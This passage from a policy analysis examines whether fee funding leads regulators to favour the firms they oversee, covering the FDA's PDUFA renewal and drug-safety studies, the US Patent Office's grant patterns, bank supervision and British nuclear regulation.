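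The FDA would also have to set money aside to rebuild the drug-review workforce to its fiscal year 2025 level, adjusted for staff it had dismissed. It could use this money only to hire and keep drug-review staff. This requirement responds to the problem of 2025 by preventing the agency from spending fees collected for reviewers on something else, but it cannot force the FDA to hire anybody. People at the April meeting doubted that the agency could attract enough qualified staff, and American Action Forum describes turnover and limited resources as a serious risk to the whole agreement.

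Other changes have more to do with the Trump administration's industrial policy than with the cost of reviewing drugs. Only American companies could get the small-business waiver. A company would get half off its application fee if it had run at least one early trial in the United States, starting after 1 October 2027. The discount is worth about $2.3 million at current rates, but Jeremy Levin, the chief executive of Ovid Therapeutics, argued in BioSpace that it comes years after a company has decided where to run its first trial. If the FDA counts a discounted application as half an application, as it does now for those without clinical data, the full fee will go up for companies that don't get the discount.

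Orphan drugs would lose part of their exemption. A company that had paid no fee for a rare-disease drug would have to pay half the full application fee when it first sought approval to sell the drug for a common disease. This seems fair, since the drug would then have a much larger market.

### Where the renewal stands

On 16 September 2026 the FDA held a public meeting on the agreement. FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) lists negotiators from BIO and PhRMA, alongside agency officials, as presenters of the changes. Both trade associations support the deal. The FDA set a 16 October deadline for written comments, after which it can revise the letter before sending it to Congress by 15 January 2027.

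American Action Forum expects the comments to influence the debate in Congress but not to reopen negotiations between the FDA and the companies. That seems likely, because any major change would upset an agreement that took them more than six months to reach. Congress is freer to change the agreement, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that lawmakers will decide the final language.

Lawmakers treat the renewal as a bill they have to pass, so they tend to attach other reforms to it. Grossman expects there could be dozens of unrelated FDA provisions this time. Each gives somebody another reason to delay the bill, while the FDA and the companies wait to learn whether the programme will continue. The current authority to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027. The president signed the previous renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old programme ran out.

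## Whether fees and deadlines changed drug safety decisions

The FDA approves drugs much faster than it did before companies paid fees, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it also approves more dangerous ones. There is good evidence that the fee programme changed how FDA staff spend their time, and some evidence that deadlines led to riskier approvals. There is much less evidence that the FDA is lenient with companies because it needs their money.

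### How fees could influence a regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation, such as rules that keep competitors out, for their own benefit. A company that may gain or lose millions from a rule has reason to hire people to influence it, while each member of the public loses too little to bother. Politicians favour the industry in return for votes and money.

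Sam Peltzman refined this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician who controls an industry's price p wants as much political support M as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, but it grows with the industry's profit π. The politician raises the price until the support gained from the industry by a further small increase equals the support lost among consumers:

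M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and M_p, which is negative, is the change in support when the price rises by a dollar. The industry gets a price above the competitive level but below the one a monopolist would choose. Drug safety works similarly, with a laxer standard in place of a higher price. An FDA that approved everything companies sent it would lose the public's support after the first disaster.

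Neither theory depends on fees, since an industry can also capture a regulator that taxpayers fund. Anyone who blames fees for a bad decision therefore has to explain how the fees made it more likely, and there are at least four possible explanations.

| Route | How it would work | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on fees | The FDA avoids upsetting the companies that pay its staff | Companies get easier treatment as fees replace taxes, even with the same staffing and deadlines |
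| Negotiated goals | Companies get the FDA to promise what matters to them | Staff time shifts towards speed and meetings with companies |
| Deadline pressure | Reviewers approve a drug before they have settled their doubts | Approvals bunch before deadlines, and those drugs cause more harm |
| Jobs in industry | Reviewers go easy on companies that might hire them | Reviewers who later join companies make more lenient decisions |

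Deadlines would put the same pressure on a tax-funded regulator, and reviewers can leave for jobs at drug companies regardless of who pays their salaries. A study that finds drug decisions got worse therefore doesn't necessarily show that the source of funding contributed.

### More staff or industry money

In the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, the economist Mary Olson gave competing explanations for the faster reviews. The fees may have paid for more reviewers, changed the FDA's priorities, or given politicians a new way to control the agency through its funding. She doubted the first explanation because there was little evidence that the FDA's budget had affected its review speed before the fees.

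In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, including about 15 years without fees. Each additional 100 staff was associated with reviews that were 3.3 months shorter, and the amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. Mark Fendrick, a co-author of the study, went further in HealthDay's *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment* (2003), saying there was "no evidence of preferential treatment".

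The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred additional staff cannot hold for every increase in staff. The FDA added about 1,000 people to drug review between 1993 and 2001, which would have saved 33 months at that rate. But the median approval time for a standard drug was only 27 months at the start, and it fell by 13 months. The effect probably shrank as the agency grew, or the study counted a different group of staff. The study also measured approval times, not drug safety, so it addresses only part of the critics' case.

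Large companies get their drugs approved faster than small ones. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested whether capture explained this, using data on 766 new drugs from 1979 to 2000. They attributed the advantage mainly to regulators' familiarity with large firms from earlier applications and preference for early treatments for a disease. Familiarity is a more innocent explanation than bribery or lobbying, but a reviewer who trusts a company may check its work less carefully.

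Dependence on fees would be more likely to make the FDA lenient towards the whole industry than towards any one company, and comparing companies with each other would not reveal such leniency. Defenders of the programme often reply to critics that no company can buy an approval, and the record of a House hearing includes the statement that paying a fee "in no way guarantees approval" (U.S. Congress, 2002). That is true, but it does not rule out leniency towards the whole industry.

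The effect of fees is hard to isolate by comparing drugs that paid a fee with drugs that did not, because the FDA has other reasons to treat many of the unpaid applications differently. Between 19% and 32% of applications a year were exempt or had their fees waived in the years after 1997, and these were largely for rare diseases, for children, or from small firms applying for the first time.

### Whether the FDA withdrew more drugs

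Another approach is to count the drugs that proved too dangerous to keep selling. *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, did this for new drugs grouped by year of approval. The GAO published the rates for each four-year period and the totals for each eight-year period, and the other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| Year of approval | New drugs approved | Later withdrawn for safety | Rate |
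|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.34% |

Withdrawal rates were similar in the eight years before fees began in 1993 (6 of 193 drugs, or 3.1%) and the eight years after (9 of 259, or 3.5%). With one fewer withdrawal in the second period, the rate would have fallen very slightly. The rise from 1.56% to 5.34% looks worrying because the FDA accepted tighter deadlines from 1997, but the rate was nearly as high in the late 1980s, before fees began. The newest drugs had also been on sale for the shortest time, so some might still have been withdrawn later.

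The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to show a real increase. GAO agreed that small numbers could cause swings but stood by its analysis. The FDA seems to be right, although the small numbers also mean that GAO could easily have missed a real increase. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no statistically significant difference in withdrawals before and after the fees, but this result has the same weakness.

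Withdrawals are also a rough measure of how dangerous a drug is. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer alternatives, while Raxar left the market after relatively few reports of harm because doctors already had other options. Seldane was dangerous when taken with medicines its label warned against, and doctors prescribed the weight-loss drug Pondimin for longer than the FDA had approved and together with another drug. A more careful review might not have prevented either problem.

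Public Citizen, a consumer group that had long criticized the fees, took GAO's report as support for its view. Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, also cited the group's 1998 survey of FDA physicians, who had opposed 27 of the drugs the agency approved over the previous three years. That number is worrying, but managers also overruled reviewers before 1992, and the survey cannot show whether they did so more often after the fees began because it covered only years with fees.

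Black-box warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, are more common than withdrawals and so give researchers more data. Frank and colleagues (2014) counted both and found that, within 16 years of approval, 26.7% of drugs approved after the fees began had received a new black-box warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of those approved earlier. Although a persistent critic of the fees, co-author Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen thought the effect on approvals probably came not only from the money but also from the changes in law, regulation and attitude that accompanied the fees and each renewal (Wolfe 2014).

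In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), Olson found that drugs reviewed faster later had more reports of serious adverse reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths. She adjusted for differences between the drugs and their patients, but doctors report only a fraction of the reactions they see, and they may report more for drugs that are new or in the news.

### Why before-and-after comparisons are so difficult

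The FDA got fees, more reviewers and deadlines at about the same time, so whatever changed after 1992 in these comparisons could be due to any of the three. In 1992 the agency also introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve drugs for serious diseases on less direct evidence of benefit.

The way drugs were used and launched also changed. American pharmacists dispensed 1.9 billion prescriptions in 1992 and 3.1 billion in 2001, so more people were exposed to any side effect the trials had missed. Companies also began launching more of their drugs in the United States first. When the FDA was slow, it could sometimes learn from harm to patients in other countries. Faster reviews took away that advantage, so they could increase the risk to Americans even if every review was just as careful as before.

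Better monitoring after approval might also produce more warnings without any change in the drugs. The 2007 law that renewed the fees gave the FDA stronger powers to require safety studies and label changes. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues reviewed 560 drugs in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* and found no overall change after the law in the time until the FDA's first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier. So the 2007 powers probably don't explain much of the increase in warnings, but the review provides little evidence about improvements in monitoring during the 1990s.

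### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn avoided much of this difficulty in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times during the fee era. Since fees helped fund the FDA's reviews of both groups, a difference between them would be evidence about deadlines rather than fee funding.

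An initial analysis found that 14% of drugs approved close to their review deadlines were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. The FDA also said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, pointed out in Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline.

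Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reported that, after corrections and the addition of more recent data, severe problems affected 15% of the 88 approvals made soon before deadlines and 5% of the other 226.

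Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs between groups would change the result substantially. The 88 deadline approvals are only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The most likely explanation is that the study counted only each drug's original deadline, although a drug gets a new one when its company resubmits it after a rejection.

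Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied this in more detail in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether deadlines affected the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of its review, given that it had not already done so.

Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, this chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month 10 under the later ten-month deadline, although the drop after the ten-month deadline was not statistically significant. This pattern is very hard to explain without the deadlines.

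Bunching of approvals just before deadlines is not harmful in itself, since a punctual agency would finish a lot of its work then. To see whether quality suffered, the researchers compared 337 drugs from the fee era, counting approvals in the last two months before a deadline as deadline approvals. They adjusted for each drug's main disease, novelty and priority status, and for the company's experience.

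The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for deadline approvals as for other approvals, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Deadline approvals also led to more safety alerts. These estimates are very uncertain. For withdrawals, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32 for the odds ratio.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the problem arose in the last weeks of a review. The FDA consults outside advisers on difficult drugs and settles the wording of the label in those weeks, and its staff had complained to government inspectors about having to rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If this explanation is right, some of the drugs may have deserved approval but needed clearer warnings from the start.

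Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the whole result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data contained several clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected the errors and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also challenged the 2008 study as an FDA official, so he was defending his agency's record, as Carpenter was defending his own work. There were so few withdrawals that the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless.

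A different group, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or a safety communication. Products approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events. The two samples overlap in time, so the confirmation is only partly independent, but it makes a simple data error less likely.

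Downing and colleagues also found that products with reviews shorter than 200 days had about half as many safety events as the rest. This counts against the view that speed itself is the danger. The quickest reviews may have been of drugs with clear evidence and few complications, while drugs that raised difficult questions took all the available time. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems because they were harder cases, even if no one rushed.

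Drugs approved after the deadline were presumably even harder to review, yet in Carpenter's data they did not raise the rate of problems in the comparison group, which counts against this explanation. But the FDA often approved those drugs only after the company had sent more data. A lower rate of problems among them could mean that reviewers needed two more months or that they needed another trial, and none of these studies can separate the two possibilities.

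Reviewers who run out of time can also meet the deadline by rejecting the drug. GAO found that the FDA sometimes did this, sending companies a letter that listed outstanding issues so that it could meet its goal without a final decision. The share of standard approvals that came at the first attempt fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. Some of the pressure therefore led to repeat reviews, an effect not captured by studies that include only approved drugs. These repeat reviews annoyed companies but probably did patients little harm.

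Deadlines probably led the FDA to approve some drugs or labels, though likely only a few, before it had properly dealt with their risks. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter thought the deadlines were effective because the agency feared outside criticism and damage to its reputation, and he preferred hiring more staff to setting deadlines.

### How the negotiated goals changed the work

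The evidence is clearer that the goals changed the staff's daily work. The 1997 renewal shortened the review deadlines and added deadlines for dealing with companies during drug development. The FDA had to schedule most meetings within 75 days of a request and write up the minutes within 30.

In 2001 the agency reviewed 101 applications for new drugs and biologics and scheduled 1,361 meetings. A typical meeting during clinical testing involved 17 reviewers. Staff told GAO that a comprehensive meeting could take 125 to 545 hours of their time, including preparation, though the meeting itself lasted two hours at most. Reviewers complained that they did not have enough time for all their work.

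FDA reviewers made time for meetings with companies partly by giving up training. The agency wanted them to spend about 20 days a year on training and professional development, but those in its biologics centre spent 12. The shortfall was smaller in the drug centre, where reviewers spent 19. Some of the meetings must have made drugs safer, since a company that learns early that its trial is too small can run a bigger one.

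The rest of the FDA lost staff as well. Between 1992 and 2000, drug and biologic review grew from 1,277 full-time posts to 2,346, while the agency's other programmes, which covered food, medical devices and generic drugs, shrank from 7,736 to 6,571. The FDA carried out fewer inspections of device manufacturers and stopped routinely inspecting those that made lower-risk products.

Other FDA safety work lost money partly because the agency had to keep spending a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review. The rule was meant to stop Congress from cutting drug review, but officials could not tell until the end of the year whether they had spent enough, so they overspent to be sure of meeting the minimum, by 23% in 1996. The fees were not the only cause, because Congress also left the agency to cover about $250 million in pay rises from its existing budget. Studies of drug withdrawals cannot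 detect any resulting harm, because it would have come from other products, such as food or pacemakers.

### Reviewers who leave for drug companies

The FDA lost reviewers faster than comparable agencies did. Between 1998 and 2000, about 10.5% of its doctors in drug review left each year, compared with 4.7% of doctors at the National Institutes of Health and 9.0% across the federal government. The rate among the FDA's mathematical statisticians was 14.1%, nearly twice the government-wide rate. FDA officials said the drug industry wanted people with regulatory experience and paid them more.

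None of this shows that anyone approved a drug to please a future employer. A reviewer might equally hope to impress companies by being thorough. Finding out would require comparing the decisions of individual reviewers who left for industry with those of their colleagues, as researchers have done with patent examiners. The drug safety studies above did not do this. They do show a loss of experience, which fees could help reduce if the agency spent them on higher pay. By 2002 it had given pay supplements to about 250 reviewers to persuade them to stay.

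### The wider case against industry funding

Some critics worry more about the FDA's overall direction than about particular drugs. In *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding* (2017), Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard argued that the negotiations held every five years give companies a say in FDA policy far beyond the speed of reviews.

*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020) reported that 81% of new drugs approved between 1995 and 1997 had support from at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works, compared with 53% between 2015 and 2017. The share fell partly because companies now develop more drugs for cancers and rare diseases, where it can be hard to find enough patients for a second trial. But in 1997, in the same act that renewed the fees, Congress also confirmed that one good trial with supporting evidence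 could be enough. This fits Wolfe's point that the laws that came with the fees may matter more than the fees.

Demasi's *From FDA to MHRA* (2022), an investigation in the *BMJ*, extended the criticism to six drug regulators. Industry provided about half of the regulator's budget in Canada, 86% in Britain and 96% in Australia, as well as 65% of the FDA's funding for human drugs. The Australian regulator denied that this funding was a conflict of interest.

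Regulators can be expected to deny that fees influence their decisions, but the percentages of their budgets that come from fees do not prove that they do. If dependence on fees had a strong effect, Australia's regulator, which depends on them more, should be noticeably laxer than Canada's. The investigation did not test this. Its findings are better evidence that the public has reason to be suspicious than that any regulator made worse decisions.

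### Weighing faster access against the harm

Faster reviews gave patients earlier access to good drugs, even if they also let through a few more dangerous ones. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* reports little evidence that the FDA was either too fast or too slow, partly because the harms and benefits of speed are hard to measure.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee programme saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs from the programme's first ten years that the FDA or companies later withdrew. By these estimates, the programme saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as were lost.

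The larger numbers are economic gains converted into years of life, not counts of lives saved. The researchers estimated gains of $14 billion to $31 billion and converted them at $100,000 for each year of life. Between $7 billion and $11 billion of this was extra profit for drug companies. Patients' own gains would come to between 70,000 and 200,000 years of life, which is still more than the estimated harm, though not by much at the lower end. The estimate of harm was meant to be an extreme upper limit for the withdrawn drugs, but it left out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

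The calculation also compares the whole programme with slower reviews, so it counts everything the extra staff achieved as a benefit of the fees. If Carpenter and colleagues were right in 2003 that the number of reviewers mattered much more than who paid them, Congress could have achieved most of the benefit by hiring them with taxpayers' money.

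## Checking other fee-funded regulators for capture

The FDA evidence is hard to interpret because fees, extra reviewers and deadlines arrived together. The effect of fees is easier to isolate at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which earns far more from some approvals than from others. Researchers can check whether it favours the approvals that earn it more, and to some extent it does. American bank supervision shows the risks of letting firms have some choice of supervisor, but it reveals less about fees. British firms have no such choice, and the latest government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation criticised it as too cautious, not too lax.

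### What the Patent Office earns from a grant

Until 1991, fees covered about half of the Patent Office's obligations. Congress then raised the fees by roughly 70% and left the office to fund almost everything from them. An inventor pays for the examination when applying. If the office grants the patent, the owner pays an issue fee, and then three renewal fees over the next eleven and a half years to keep it in force.

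*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) lists the patent fees for 2011. A large company paid $1,090 for an examination that cost the patent office about $3,600 on average. The issue fee was $1,510, and the renewal fees were $980, $2,480 and $4,110. Individuals, small firms and non-profit bodies paid half as much. The table shows the fees minus the cost of the examination, leaving out the small cost of issuing and renewing a patent.

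| What happens to the application | Large company | Small applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The office refuses it | −$2,510 | −$3,055 |
| The office grants it and the owner never renews | −$1,000 | −$2,300 |
| The office grants it and the owner always renews | +$6,570 | +$1,485 |

The office therefore lost money on every refusal and had to make it up from successful applicants. To cover the cost of examining a group of applications, it had to grant at least a share g of them:

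g = (C − E) ÷ (I + r₁M₁ + r₂M₂ + r₃M₃)

C is the cost of an examination, E is the examination fee and I is the issue fee. M₁ to M₃ are the renewal fees, and r₁ to r₃ are the shares of patents that owners renew at each stage, which averaged about 85%, 63% and 44% between 1983 and 2010. At those rates, a grant to a large company brought in about $5,710, so the patent office had to grant 44% of large companies' applications to break even on them. If renewals fell by a fifth, it would have to grant 52%, although the inventions would be no better. It would lose money on small applicants even if it granted all their applications.

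### Whether grants followed the money

Grant rates change for many reasons, so comparing the years before and after 1991 would prove little. Frakes and Wasserman compared technologies instead. Owners paid the first renewal fee on about 94% of semiconductor patents but only 62% of patents for amusement devices. If money influenced decisions, the grant rate for semiconductors should have risen relative to the rate for amusement devices once the office depended on fees. They tested this across 37 technologies from 1987 to 2010 with a model that was roughly:

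grant rate = β × (after 1991) × (renewal rate) + technology effect + year effect + error

The technology effect accounts for some technologies always having higher grant rates, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed all grant rates in the same year. β measures how much more the grant rate rose after 1991 in technologies with higher renewal rates.

The estimate of β was 59, which means that if one technology's renewal rate was ten percentage points higher than another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 points more after the reform, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of technologies gave a gap of 6.8 points.

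The same method showed that the grant rate for large companies rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to the rate for small applicants. The average grant rate was 70%. Congress had halved the fees for small applicants to help them, but the discount also meant that the office earned less from each of their patents.

The bias was stronger when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman measured its finances each year by dividing the income from patents it had already granted by the net cost of examining its backlog. At the average ratio of 0.40, their estimates imply that a difference of ten percentage points in renewal rates led to a gap of about 5.4 points in grant rates. The gap in grant rates grew to about 8.3 points at a ratio of 0.30 and disappeared near 0.59.

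The effect also depended on whether the office could spend the extra money. Until 2003, Congress regularly kept some of the fees for other purposes. In those years, a ten-point difference in renewal rates had an effect of about 3.4 points, compared with 10.5 points after Congress stopped. This explanation overlaps with financial strain, because the office's finances were also worse in the later years. When the researchers included both in the comparison of technologies, the effect of financial strain was no longer statistically significant, though it still was in the comparison of large and small applicants.

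Officials seem to have leaned towards granting applications when they needed money to do their job, and the researchers concluded that the officials were not simply trying to enlarge their budget. This is only mildly reassuring, since an underfunded regulator is also likely to have too little time to check applications.

Some other change after 1991 could explain the gap between technologies, which didn't open until several years after the reform. The researchers attribute this delay to a boost in income when the office began collecting the last renewal fee. They found no similar trend before 1991, and the results held when they excluded software and business methods, where the law had become more generous. Large companies also filed relatively more applications after the reform, so they are unlikely to have become choosier about what to submit.

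The method measures only differences between groups, so it cannot show how many extra patents the office granted in total or which of them were invalid. Still, its results are better evidence that fees influenced decisions than anything in the drug studies.

A regulator can show bias in how quickly it handles applications, as well as in which ones it approves. *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) found that when fees threatened to fall short of costs, the US Patent and Trademark Office gave some technologies higher grant rates, shorter waits or both. A permissioning regulator could apply the same standard to every firm but deal with the most lucrative applications first.

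A fee payable only on approval is the worst arrangement because the regulator loses the fee if it refuses. HSE and the FDA avoid this by charging for an assessment whatever the outcome, although either may collect more later from a firm that goes ahead. A wrong approval can also do more harm in safety regulation than in patenting, because a court can cancel a bad patent but cannot reverse the harm from an explosion.

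### Banks with a choice of supervisor

American banks can choose between a national charter and a state one, and the choice affects who supervises them. JPMorgan Chase switched its largest bank from a national to a state charter and later switched it back. A supervisor that depends on fees from the banks it oversees has reason to worry that a strict decision will prompt a bank to switch charters.

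Supervisors are hard to compare when banks can choose between them, because a bank planning to take risks might pick a lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying examiners assigned on a fixed schedule. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternated every 12 or 18 months in inspecting many state-chartered banks. The same bank therefore got both kinds of examiner, and its financial health did not determine which came next.

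Examiners rate a bank on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners lowered these ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and raised them less often. The gap was largest for management, probably because rating it takes the most judgement. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital.

State examiners were probably not just correcting for federal examiners who were too harsh. States with more lenient examiners later had more bank failures, and banks there were less likely to repay government aid from the financial crisis. A bank was also more likely to fail if its state examiners had been much more lenient than its federal ones.

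Agarwal and colleagues provide strong evidence that state examiners were lenient with banks, but not that fees caused the leniency. Examiners were more lenient mainly when the local economy was weak, and unemployment was the most important factor. States with fewer staff and less money were also more lenient. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Removing fees would do little to reduce leniency that comes from fear of deepening a local recession.

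*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) directly examines regulators' funding, using evidence from banking. It was still a working paper in 2017, according to the reference list of *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, so it is a weaker basis for policy than published work.

The best-known failure is Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets that collapsed in 2008. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal supervisor of savings banks, oversaw it alongside the federal deposit insurer. A congressional investigation largely blamed the collapse on inconsistent supervision by the two agencies, which had delayed action to correct the bank's problems.

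The government later abolished the OTS. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that its former banks then faced stricter supervision. The banks also increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% on average, which is evidence against the assumption that a lenient regulator is good for business. But the closure changed both who supervised these banks and any incentive that came from competing for them, so it shows that the OTS had been more lenient than its replacement without showing why.

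Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors anticipated most bank failures with high accuracy, so ignorance is probably not the main reason for delays like these. They also found that stricter supervision during the financial crisis made banks recognise more of their losses. An auditor looking for capture should therefore check how long a regulator takes to act on a problem it has already recorded.

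### What the British evidence can show

The main British evaluations did not measure whether charging changed HSE's or ONR's decisions. Neither Deloitte & Touche nor the panel on Fee for Intervention had a way to estimate what inspectors would have done without the fees. BEIS reviewed ONR more broadly and judged that it regulated effectively. The review relied on documents, discussions with ONR and interviews with more than 40 outsiders. These outsiders could describe ONR's reputation but were unlikely to detect a slight bias in its decisions.

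A nuclear operator cannot take its fees to another regulator, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) earns nothing extra by deciding in the operator's favour. If anything, a difficult decision brings in more money than an easy one because it takes more hours. The remaining risk of favouritism is indirect and comes mostly from ONR's dependence on a few firms, since two of them provide more than half of its fee income.

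ONR's enforcement record could help show whether it went easier on its two biggest payers. ONR had prosecution costs in 2025/26, so it was willing to take dutyholders to court, but those costs don't show whether it treated the two biggest payers differently. They probably have more complicated sites and get far more inspections, so they might receive more enforcement notices than other firms even if ONR favoured them. A fair comparison would count notices and prosecutions per 1,000 hours of inspection and allow for the hazards at each site.

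Fingleton found that nuclear regulators often made decisions that were too conservative and too costly for the risk involved. A regulator that favoured the firms that pay it the most would not normally do this. He also reported that most organisations he consulted stressed how much people trusted British nuclear regulators, at home and abroad.

Two things weaken this evidence. First, firms generally have an interest in calling their regulator too strict, and Fingleton's report does not directly cite the responses to his consultation, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the complaint came from the industry. Second, as Stigler pointed out, established firms may welcome rules that keep out competitors, and expensive safety requirements could do this in nuclear power. Strictness alone therefore does not rule out capture, although nothing in Fingleton's account suggests that existing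 operators wanted such requirements to keep out competitors.

### Telling over-servicing from caution

A regulator might bill 400 hours for an assessment that should take 250 because it is overcautious or because it is inventing work to raise money, and the invoice would look the same either way. The method used on the Patent Office suggests how to tell which. If money is the reason, hours on comparable assessments should rise when the regulator's income is behind forecast and fall when it is ahead. If caution is the reason, hours should stay high in both cases.

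Fingleton argued that regulators are cautious because the system punishes them for failures but cannot reward them for successes, and because they can excuse a poor outcome by showing that they followed the process. In his experience, the same problems occur in other sectors. These incentives have little to do with billing, since an inspector on a fixed salary would have the same reasons to ask for one more study even if taxpayers paid for every hour.

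There is also some evidence against deliberate over-servicing at ONR, which has spent well below its budget when it had less work than expected. A regulator padding its bills would have found something else to charge for. But ONR may have had nobody to charge, because the companies designing new reactors had not yet asked it to do any work.

Firms billed for a regulator's hours should have a reason to challenge excessive ones. Fingleton doubted that this works in nuclear power, where many firms are near-monopolies and so have little financial reason to cut costs or challenge disproportionate decisions. Itemising the invoice does little to limit hours if the firm can pass the cost on to its customers.

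Over-servicing may also affect which work a regulator chooses more than how long it spends on that work. A regulator that charges full-cost rates has little to gain from padding hours, but it can still neglect work that nobody pays for, as HSE did when its inspectors stopped attending a regional safety group. Invoices would not show this neglect, so an auditor would also need timesheets for uncharged work.

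### Matching safeguards to faults

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firms owe the fee whatever the decision | The regulator loses money by refusing | Approval may still lead to years of later fees |
| Firms cannot choose their regulator | Supervisors compete by being lenient | Firms can move abroad or stay below a threshold |
| Someone outside the regulator approves the rates | The regulator inflates its costs | The approver may not know whether the hours were necessary |
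| Inspectors stay out of billing | Inspectors favour chargeable work or hesitate to upset a debtor | Managers still have an income forecast to meet |
| Public money pays for work firms would not fund | The regulator neglects research, free advice or prosecutions | A government can cut the money |
| Payers have no veto over performance goals | Firms use their fees to obtain deadlines that suit them | Deadlines set by politicians can also rush reviewers |
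| Staff must wait before joining firms they regulated | Inspectors go easy on possible employers | Recruitment may become harder |

A partial version of the first safeguard can backfire. Frakes and Wasserman considered raising examination fees while keeping a smaller charge on successful applicants. The Patent Office would run short of money less often, but when it did, each grant would bring in less, so the office would have to grant more patents to close the same gap. In testimony to the Senate, Wasserman proposed setting examination fees equal to the cost of examination and abolishing the issue fee. Renewal fees could remain, because they encourage owners to give up patents they no longer need, but the office would not have to keep all the money.

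Barring firms from choosing their regulator has the clearest logic of the seven. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical paper on markets in which AI companies would pay private regulators, predicts that companies would pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. A single public regulator avoids that problem, but it loses no business if it is badly run, so somebody else has to monitor its costs and delays.

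Outside approval of fees is not enough to prevent capture, and it can cause problems of its own. Congress controlled patent fees until 2011 and set the examination fee at less than a third of the cost, even for large companies, so the Patent Office came to depend on granting patents for revenue. Congress then let the office set its own fees, but Wasserman (2012) complained that its first proposal still relied unnecessarily on money from successful applicants. Whoever approves the fees should have to ensure they cover the cost of reaching a decision. Even a regulator that can set its own fees may be unable to change them quickly enough in a financial crisis, because making new rules can take years.

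The Patent Office's bias was stronger when its finances were weak. This suggests that a regulator also needs enough money to get through a bad year, a safeguard missing from the table. With a reserve or a standby grant, it would be less tempted to approve something, or bill for it, to meet its payroll. ONR's small cash balance is a weakness in this respect, though there is no sign that it has affected a decision.

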